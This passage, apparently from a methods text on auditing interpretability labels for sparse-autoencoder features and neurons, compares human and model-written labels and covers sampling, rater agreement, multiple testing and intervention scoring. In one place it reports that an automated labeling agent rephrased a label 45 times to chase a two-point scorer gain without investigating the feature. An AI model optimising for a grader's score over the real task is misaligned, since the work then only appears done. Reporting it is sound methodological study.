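Two years later, Paulo and colleagues compared labels that people wrote for 100 sparse-autoencoder features with labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labels scored about the same on fuzzing, with medians of 0.75 for people, 0.76 for Llama and 0.75 for Claude, and on detection, with medians of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.75. People's labels did better on simulation, with a median of 0.36 compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.30 for Claude.

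People did clearly worse in *Automating interpretability with agents*, by Parkhamchuk and Payne. Interpretability researchers labeled 27 features in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. They could test their own prompts on Neuronpedia and strengthen a feature to see how the output changed. The automated agent had similar tools, while EleutherAI's pipeline wrote each label in one step from activating examples.

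| Author of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| EleutherAI's pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's headline figures mix two measures. The 58% for people is a detection score, while the 82% and 84% are averages of all three scores. People scored 16 points below the pipeline on the average and 27 points below it on detection. The human label had the highest average for only one of the 27 features.

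These three tests don't establish that models have overtaken people at writing explanations, because the scorer, the type of unit and the instructions to the human authors changed between the first test and the last, along with the explainer.

### Whether a model scorer favors machine-written labels

In Parkhamchuk and Payne's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the machine labels and scored every label, including the human ones. For one feature, the pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

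The content of the labels is unlikely to explain that gap. Both labels fit any passage that contains "so far", so they differ only on passages with "thus far" or "to date". Few random inactive passages would contain either phrase, and if the feature is active on passages that do, the human label should score higher. Haiku probably misapplied the longer human label.

Results for the simplest features suggest the same problem. In five of the 27 features, a single token accounted for at least half of all activation. The experts' labels for these five averaged 70.0% on the three scores, compared with 89.5% for the pipeline's, even though experts should find such features easy to describe.

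Other human labels described a feature's effect on the model's output rather than the input that activates it. One researcher wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's description of the input scored 85.5%. Detection tests only how well a label predicts when the feature is active, so the lower score doesn't mean that the researcher was wrong about the feature's effect.

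In earlier results from Paulo and colleagues, human labels did as well on fuzzing and detection as those from Llama 70B, their usual explainer and scorer. A general preference for machine-written text would not fit those results. Parkhamchuk and Payne instead blame the qualifications in their human labels, which had to cover weak activations, edge cases and effects on output. They consider these labels better than the machine ones, but by criteria they set themselves. A blind comparison by other readers would be stronger evidence.

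The scorer can also shape the machine labels. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like the pipeline's because the scorer rewarded that style. The agent rephrased one feature's label 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and the pipeline.

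To measure the scorer's influence, an auditor could have both people and a model predict activations from machine-written and human-written labels. Suppose the model scores 84% with the machine labels and 68% with the human ones, while people score 80% and 78%. The machine labels lead by 16 points when the model predicts but by only 2 when people do, so 14 points of the lead depend on the choice of scorer.

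### Reducing the cost of human predictions

Oikarinen and colleagues developed a cheaper way to test explanations with people, using neurons in image models instead of sparse-autoencoder features. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, marked which images contained the concept in a label. The label's score was the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activation over the whole image collection. Having three raters check every image would cost about $600 per label.

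A small random sample is inadequate when the concept is rare. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often. They estimated where the concept occurs with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. An image was more likely to be sampled if SigLIP's estimate and the neuron's activation were both high.

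To correct for the uneven selection, each answer has the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing image $x$ under uniform sampling and $q(x)$ is the probability actually used. An image that is 50 times as likely to enter the sample counts for one-fiftieth as much. The method reached about the same accuracy as random sampling with one-thirtieth of the images.

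Raters also made mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues had nine people judge each of 300 images for clear concepts such as "lizard", and 13% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, if 10 of 10,000 images contained a lizard, a rater would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

Bayes' rule takes this into account. If $a$ of $m$ raters say that the concept is present, the error rate is $\eta$ and the prior probability is $\beta$, the probability that it really is present is

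$$P = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\beta)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

With an error rate of 13% and a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers give only a 31% probability that the concept is present, but a majority vote would treat it as present. With a prior of 50%, the same answers give a probability of 98%.

Using SigLIP to set a separate prior for each image reduced the number of ratings needed about fivefold. Using the same 1% prior for every image worked only about as well as a majority vote. Most of the reduction therefore comes from a model's predictions, which is a drawback for an auditor who wants human ratings as an independent check.

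In their main study, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five explanation methods on 200 neurons, with two raters and 90 images per label, for $720 in total. The winning method had also used SigLIP to choose its labels. In one of the two image models, using SigLIP's priors instead of the uniform prior nearly doubled its lead over the runner-up, from 0.028 to 0.052 in average correlation.

Auditors of text features could use an embedding model in place of SigLIP, but they would have to measure the error rate again, because judging whether a passage is sarcastic is harder than spotting a lizard in an image. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd raters may favor simple descriptions over ones that require special knowledge, so labels about chemistry or computer security may need expert raters.

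### Blinding, false labels and rater agreement

Raters may trust a label more if they know that an expert wrote it or that it has a high automated score, so an auditor should hide the author and the score. The label's style can still reveal the author. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne found an 89-word machine-written label where 14 words were enough. Setting the same length limit for every label would make the source harder to guess.

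The choice of passages matters as much as the blinding. Raters should see passages where the feature is inactive, including near misses, and passages from its whole activation range. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's test, the weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total.

Mixing in false labels without telling the raters, as in the shuffled control, shows how often they accept a wrong label. Suppose they accept 79% of the real labels and 30% of the false ones. If they accept every accurate label and 30% of the inaccurate ones, only 70% of the real labels are accurate, because 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79. The true figure could be lower, since a slightly wrong label is harder to reject than one from a random feature. Taking the false labels from similar features makes the test harder.

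At least two people should rate the same labels independently. Suppose two raters judge 100 labels, with these invented results.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 86 labels, which sounds good, but both accept nearly everything. If they had accepted labels at random at these rates, they would still have agreed on 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12, or 80.4%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

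$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.29$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters provide little evidence about which labels are bad.

Adding false labels makes kappa more informative. If both raters accepted 43 labels, both rejected 43, and each accepted 7 that the other rejected, they would again agree on 86%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.72. An auditor should also report kappa for the real labels alone, because obviously false labels can raise the combined kappa.

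### People as the final standard

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no measure of interpretability more than human judgment. Human judgment is the right standard for whether a label is clear to its users, but it cannot settle whether the label is accurate, because a rater can wrongly predict the feature's activations, which can be measured.

Raters can also agree on a mistake. If all the passages come from news articles, people are as likely as a model to approve a label that fails on chat logs. People and language models also share many word associations, so a rater might accept the label "deception" for ten scenes from crime novels, just as the model did. A second rater with the same passages would probably agree, and kappa would be high.

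Reviewers cannot see some patterns just by reading the text. Bricken and colleagues found three features that were active on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third had no obvious rule. The team eventually noticed that the third feature's strongest examples contained strings that decode to ordinary text, while the other two features' strongest examples did not. A rater judging by eye would have accepted "base64 strings" as an explanation for all three.

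People can also find patterns that a model misses. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's review of 50 machine labels, one label described a feature as responding to "short substrings", but a person found that the feature responded to tokens ending in "u". A program could check that rule on every token in a large collection, without human or language model judgment.

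## Sampling a dictionary and what a sample can prove

People can check a few hundred labels in a dictionary, or a few thousand with a large budget. Any claim about the rest of a million-feature dictionary is an inference from that sample.

The population is the set of features the claim is about, such as every feature in one dictionary. The sampling frame is the list the auditor draws from. The estimand is the quantity to be estimated, such as the share of labels that are wrong. The auditor also needs to define "wrong" before checking starts, for instance as a balanced accuracy below 70% on new passages.

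The frame is often much smaller than the population. Tian and colleagues' conditions for their sensitivity test excluded 79% of the features in their widest dictionaries. If an auditor used the same conditions and found that 10% of the remaining labels were wrong, the rate for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 2.1%, if every excluded label were right, to 81.1%, if every excluded label were wrong. A larger sample from the same frame would not narrow that range.

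*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a 45% pass rate for removing features, but that rate covers only 405 of the 28,672 features in its four dictionaries, or 1.4%. The researchers' earlier rankings had produced worse sets of features to test. When they ranked features by how often they were active, every top feature had "the" as its main token. Another ranking returned features whose main tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the test text, too few to test.

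The quantity being estimated also depends on the test conditions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how often a compressed version of a small image classifier made the same predictions as the original after matching changes to both networks' internal values. Agreement was 99.0% when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped and 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but neither can be interpreted without the swap rate.

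### What "10% of labels are wrong" can mean

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the label of feature $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error rate is a weighted average,

$$\theta_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the weights $w_i$ can change it a great deal. Here is an invented dictionary of one million features.

| Group | Features | Share of all activations | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50,000 | 80% | 1,000 (2%) |
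| Medium | 250,000 | 19% | 15,000 (6%) |
| Rare | 700,000 | 1% | 84,000 (12%) |

Of the million labels, 100,000 are wrong, so the error rate is 10% if every feature counts equally. If features are weighted by how often they activate, the rate is 2.9%, assuming that within each group, features with wrong labels activate as often as those with right ones. The weighted rate is more useful to someone who reads the labels of the features active on a document, because most of those features will be common ones.

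An operator whose alarm relies on 20 particular features should give those 20 all the weight. If eight of them have wrong labels, the error rate for that operator is 40%. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three figures for the same dictionary, so a percentage without its weights is little help in judging the risk to a given user.

### Samples of 400, 300 and 1,000

Suppose an auditor draws 400 features at random from the million and finds 40 wrong labels. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

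$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the sample size, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is 7.4% to 13.3%, or about 74,000 to 133,000 wrong labels. If many auditors each drew their own sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The size of the dictionary hardly affects the width of the interval. Finding 40 errors in 400 checks would give practically the same interval for a dictionary of 100,000 features as for one of 34 million. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks.

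In the second case, the auditor checks 300 random labels and finds none wrong. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, so the dictionary could still contain about 10,000 wrong labels. To lower the bound to 100 wrong labels, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 labels without finding an error, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per label.

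The third case is a search for one dangerous feature. Random sampling estimates rates well, but it is impractical for finding a specific feature. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of a million has a 0.1% chance of including any given one. If the dictionary contained ten dangerous features, the chance of drawing at least one would be about 1%. For a 95% chance of drawing one particular feature, the auditor would need a sample of 950,000.

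### Stratified and two-stage sampling

In the invented dictionary, a random sample of 400 would contain about 20 common features, and most such samples would include no wrong labels from that group. Stratified sampling avoids this. The auditor divides the features into groups by activation frequency, draws a random sample from each group, and combines the results as

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

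where $W_h$ is the weight of group $h$, $p_h$ is its error rate and $n_h$ is the number of features drawn from it. The best way to divide the 400 checks depends on the estimand. These are the standard errors, in percentage points.

| Estimand | Checks in proportion to group size | Equal number of checks per group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, all features equal (10%) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Wrong labels, weighted by activation (2.9%) | 2.5 | 1.0 |

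Checking an equal number from each group makes the activation-weighted estimate much more precise and the equal-weighted one somewhat less precise. The auditor must still weight the groups' error rates, because a simple average of the three would give 6.7%, which is neither the activation-weighted nor the equal-weighted error rate.

The auditor should list features that were never active in the auditor's text as a separate group, stating how many there are and leaving their error rate blank.

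Most label audits also involve a second stage of sampling, because the auditor draws features and then draws passages on which to test each label. With $n$ features and $m$ passages per feature, the standard error of the average accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between features and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between passages for the same feature. Suppose the average accuracy is 75% and $\sigma_b$ is 15 points. Testing 400 labels on 100 passages each gives a standard error of 0.78 points. Testing 4,000 labels on ten passages each takes the same 40,000 judgments and gives 0.31 points.

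But ten passages are too few to decide whether any one label is wrong, so this design suits an auditor who only wants the average. Treating the 40,000 judgments in the 400-feature design as independent would give a standard error of 0.22 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

### Reporting a risk-based search separately

Since a random sample is unlikely to include a particular dangerous feature, an auditor should also search for features that matter, such as those with labels about deception or poisons. Suppose 45 of 100 features from such a search have wrong labels. Pooling them with the random sample, in which 40 of 400 labels were wrong, would give 85 of 500, or 17%, which doesn't estimate the error rate of any population. The auditor should report 10%, with its interval, for the dictionary, and 45 of 100 for the search.

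In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain that a tester who looks for difficult cases, and uses the results so far to decide where to look next, can't use those cases to estimate average performance. They propose testing two other claims: that no group making up at least a stated share of the cases performs below a set threshold, and that the auditor's own strategy will eventually find such a group.

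A search that finds no bad groups is strong evidence that none exist only if the auditor was good enough to find one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, finding nothing becomes equivalent to there being no bad group, provided the auditor's strategy always eventually finds one if it exists. They warn against broad claims of robustness after a weak search. Their result also covers only groups above the minimum share, and one feature in a million would fall below almost any minimum an auditor could feasibly test.

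An exception applies when the auditor knows each feature's probability of selection. Asiaee lets the sampler concentrate on likely failures and corrects for this with importance weights, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with images. The auditor can change the probabilities during the audit, as long as they set them before seeing the next result. If a share $\alpha$ of the draws targets likely failures and the rest follow the original distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.43 for $\alpha = 0.3$.

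In Asiaee's main test, it took 131 trials with the targeted draws and 64 without them to show that the compressed network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. The targeted draws were more useful for finding failures. An auditor who picks features by hunch has no selection probabilities, so they can't make this correction.

### Combining machine checks with human checks

A language model can check every label in the dictionary, but its error rate is unknown. People can check only a few labels, but their checks can be used to correct the model's estimate. Suppose the model flags 12% of all labels as wrong. In a random sample of 500 features, it flags 11% of the labels and people reject 15%. The model's rate is 4 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole dictionary is 12% + 4%, or 16%.

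Write $f_i$ for the model's verdict on label $i$ and $Y_i$ for the human one, with 1 meaning wrong. With $N$ features in the dictionary and $n$ in the shared sample $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Survey statisticians have called this the difference estimator since the 1970s. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning system. They acknowledge that their estimate of an average is the difference estimator, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) sets the two formulas side by side.

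The estimate is unbiased even if the model is a poor judge, but only under certain conditions:

- The 500 shared features are a random sample of the same dictionary. If people checked only features with clear activating examples, the correction would apply only to those.
- The model judges the shared features in the same way as the others, with the same prompt and the same kind of passages.
- Nobody used the 500 human verdicts to train the model or adjust its prompt. Otherwise the model would look better on those features than on the rest.

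A sample with unequal selection probabilities needs weights. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives a version of the correction that weights each difference $Y_i - f_i$ by its survey weight. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) discusses versions for stratified and clustered samples, and explains that an average of predictions alone is untrustworthy because the predictor can be biased. The correction assumes the human verdicts are correct, so any errors by the raters remain in the 16%.

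The precision depends on how often people and the model agree on individual labels. This invented breakdown of the 500 is one possible split that fits the totals above.

| | People reject | People accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Model does not flag | 30 | 415 | 445 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

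where the two variances are those of the differences and of the model's verdicts. The second term disappears when the model has checked the entire dictionary, because its average is then exact. The interval is 13.5% to 18.5%, compared with 11.9% to 18.1% from the human verdicts alone. People would have to check about 810 features to get the same precision without the model.

If the model and the raters had rejected only 15 of the same labels, with the same totals, the estimate would still be 16%, but the margin would grow from 2.5 points to 3.9. That is wider than the 3.1 points from people alone, so the model's verdicts would have made the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) identified this weakness and added a parameter $\lambda$ that controls how much the predictions count. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), rearranged, the estimate is

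$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s} f_i\right)$$

The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. For the table, a $\lambda$ of about 0.75 gives the most precise estimate, 15.75%. The same figure can be calculated from the rates at which people rejected labels, which were 45 of the 55 that the model flagged and 30 of the 445 that it didn't. Applying those rates to the 120,000 flagged and 880,000 unflagged labels in the dictionary gives about 157,500 wrong labels out of one million. For the less accurate model, the best $\lambda$ is only 0.14, and the interval is about as wide as with people alone.

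The correction improves the estimated rate but doesn't fix any individual verdict. By the same calculation, the model did not flag about 59,000 of the wrong labels, and the auditor doesn't know which ones they are.

### Testing thousands of features at once

Some audits test every feature individually, for example to find those connected with a model's mistakes. The usual test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the feature is unconnected. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 features and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a find. If no features are connected, the auditor should expect 5,000 finds, all false. If 1,000 are connected and the test detects 80% of them, there will be about 800 true finds and 4,950 false ones, so 86% of the finds will be false.

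Label scores have the same problem. A scorer that guesses on 20 passages will get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. Among 100,000 useless labels, roughly 2,070 would therefore score 75% or more.

The strictest corrections limit the probability of even one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied Holm's method to 24,576 features of GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and it succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. After the correction, 146 features still differed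 significantly between failures and successes. Without it, chance alone would produce about 1,200 false positives.

An auditor looking for candidates to study further may accept some false finds in order to get more true ones. False-discovery-rate control keeps the expected share of false finds at or below a chosen limit, $q$. At $q = 0.1$, the share would average at most 10% over many repetitions of the whole procedure, though any one list could have more. The method does not limit how many real connections the auditor misses.

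In November 2025, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a form of this control to features of Pythia 70M and the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. The method uses knockoffs, artificial variables constructed to have the same correlations as the real features but no connection of their own with sentiment. A regression then predicts sentiment from the features and their knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the regression's coefficient for feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the one for its knockoff, the feature's score is

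$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature with no connection should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

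$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula holds only if at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a feature may miss the threshold if the test was too weak or if the feature represents something real that has nothing to do with movie reviews. The suggested wording, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", is also wrong, because the 10% limit applies to the average proportion of false positives over repetitions, not to the proportion in any one list.

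The study covers the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 features, or 1.6%, and leaves out the rare ones, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to match the features' real distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but a sparse feature is exactly zero on most text, so the 10% limit is at best approximate.

Although the procedure controls false finds, passing the test shows only that a feature is associated with sentiment. It doesn't validate the feature's label, which the procedure never uses, or show that the feature affects the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that associations in ordinary text generally don't determine what happens when someone changes a feature.

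### Stopping early

An ordinary p-value is valid when the sample size doesn't depend on the results, but auditors often check some passages, look at the result, and continue if it is nearly convincing. Each look is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold. If there is no effect and the auditor takes five equally spaced looks at roughly normal data, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 14%. If the auditor keeps looking indefinitely, a false positive is certain, as Zhou and colleagues note.

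An anytime-valid test lets the auditor stop at any time. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and rises or falls like a gambler's money. If there is no effect, the bets are fair or worse, so the expected total is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops. The probability that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who stops and reports an effect as soon as it reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

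An auditor can test whether a label predicts better than guessing by using it on equal numbers of active and inactive passages in random order. The auditor starts with a total of 1, then multiplies it by 1.6 after each correct prediction and by 0.4 after each wrong one. Guessing makes the two outcomes equally likely, so the multiplier averages 1. Seven correct predictions in a row bring the total to 26.8, which is enough to reject guessing. If one prediction is wrong, the auditor needs nine correct ones.

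Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies this to sparse-autoencoder features. For each one, Khera compares the model's behavior with and without the feature and updates a running total, known as an e-value. A procedure called e-BH then controls the false-discovery rate across features. With $K$ features and a limit of $\alpha$, it accepts the largest number $k$ for which the $k$ highest e-values are all at least

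$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

The guarantee holds even when the features' results depend on one another, which matters because many features are active on the same text. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs. On the sentence-completion task about Mary and John, it accepted six of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small at $\alpha = 0.05$. Each of the six needed an e-value of at least 297 under the formula. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task.

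Knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected no features on the same data, but the comparison may be unfair. Because of the 1 in its numerator, the threshold rule that Enkhbayar used selects either at least 20 features or none at a limit of 0.05. If Khera used the same rule and limit, and only about six features mattered, knockoffs had to return an empty list.

Each label needs stronger evidence as the number of features grows. To accept a single label among 100,000, e-BH requires an e-value of two million, or 31 correct predictions in a row in the example above. If 1,000 labels qualify together, each needs an e-value of only 2,000, or 17 correct predictions in a row.

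*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that a test that can be stopped at any time is in practice less powerful than one designed for a fixed sample size. Intervals that remain valid under repeated checking are similarly wider. For the sample with 40 wrong labels in 400, the simplest such interval in Asiaee's paper has a margin of 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the Wilson interval.

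Asiaee's betting intervals need fewer trials because they adapt to how much the results vary. With them, the compressed network reached the 90% standard in 64 trials, compared with 1,141 for the simple version. An auditor who can set the number of checks in advance and keep to it should still use the Wilson interval.

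## Tests by intervention and against known answers

An explanation of a feature can describe the inputs that activate it or its effect on the model's output, and the two descriptions can differ even when both are right. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when strengthened. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither shows alone.

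Detection, fuzzing and simulation test only explanations of inputs. To test an explanation of effects, a researcher has to change the feature while the model is running. Ablation removes the feature's contribution to the activations, and steering adds more of it:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i \qquad\qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + c\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature's value, $d_i$ is its direction and $c$ is an amount the researcher chooses. Both edits leave the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

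Ablation shows whether the output depends on the feature in a particular text, but it changes nothing where the feature is inactive. Steering works on any text, so a researcher can use it on a feature that has never been active. However, steering shows what the feature can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

### GPT-4's neuron explanations under both tests

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons as claims about which inputs activate a neuron and as claims about the neuron's effects. For the input test, the researchers randomly chose 300 neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or higher. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each explanation, and the researchers measured how often these words activated the neuron. They also searched a large text collection for words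 that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the matching words, and about half of the words that activated them did not match. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). However, all the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

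The paper shows how a bad explanation can get a perfect score from GPT-4. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five excerpts with the strongest activations and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does, so the test would almost never reveal the error.

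For the effect test, the researchers copied neuron values from one run of the model into another. In the paper's example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's value while the model processes the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, then insert that value into the 2023 run. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

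The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capital cities. For each task, the researchers ranked a layer's neurons by GPT-4's judgment of how well the relevant label fit them, then swapped the values of the highest-ranked ones. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Using labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but far worse than choosing neurons whose measured activations matched the concept. Swapping the entire layer did change the answers, so the layer contained the relevant information, but the labels gave almost no help in finding it.

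OpenAI had warned that its explanations left out the neurons' effects, so this result doesn't contradict its claims. But it means that someone who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random. The researchers also found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer, which suggests that the poor result was due partly to the neurons themselves and not only to their labels.

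### Scoring the effect of a feature

For sparse-autoencoder features, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer then reads each continuation and estimates how likely the label is as a description of what the passage contains an increased amount of. If $z$ is the label, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ one without it, the score is

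$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

Suppose the label is "reputation", and its average log-probability is −6 after the altered continuations and −9 after the normal ones. The score is 3, so the label is typically about 20 times as likely after the intervention.

Strong interventions can get high scores too easily. If a researcher adds so much of a feature that the model repeats one word, the effect is simple to describe, but so would be the effect of almost any direction at that strength. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities $p$ without the intervention and $p_I$ with it:

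$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_I(t \mid x)}\Big]$$

If a model gives two words a 50% chance each and the intervention changes these chances to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues adjusted the amount they added until the divergence was within about 10% of a common target.

They took 40 prompts per feature and cut each off at the first token where the feature was active. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a label from ten of the prompts, based on which next tokens became more likely. It then scored the label on continuations of the other 30, each up to eight tokens long. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features scored higher than features of a random dictionary, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones.

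Intervention scores also had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of the same features' input labels. Some features with poor input labels therefore have effects that are easy to describe. The input label for the "reputation" feature, for example, has a detection score of only 0.6. An auditor who discarded every feature with a low detection or fuzzing score would lose features like this one, which may be among the most useful for controlling the model.

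The negative correlation did not appear in every layer. Nearly all the intervention scores were low in early layers, and layer 41 also showed little correlation, which Paulo and colleagues could not explain. A low input score is therefore a reason to test a feature's effect, but it doesn't predict a clear effect.

### Descriptions drawn from the model's output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compared the usual labels, written from activating examples, with labels written from the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses. Each label had to pass two tests:

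- Input test: Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher in the first group.
- Output test: the subject model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature held at a high value. GPT-4o mini read the label and three sets of continuations, one from this feature and two from random features, and had to pick the right set.

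Labels based on activating examples did better on the input test, and labels based on output tokens did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually produced the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, this beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

The output test is hard to pass even for the best labels. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, while the best methods reached about 66% for features in the residual stream and only 45% to 50% for those in the MLP layers. The researchers describe the test as fairly noisy. The input test is lenient, because one strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough to pass.

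The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, such as business competition and war. For the remaining 13, the two labels had no clear relation. All these labels had passed both tests, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the dictionary.

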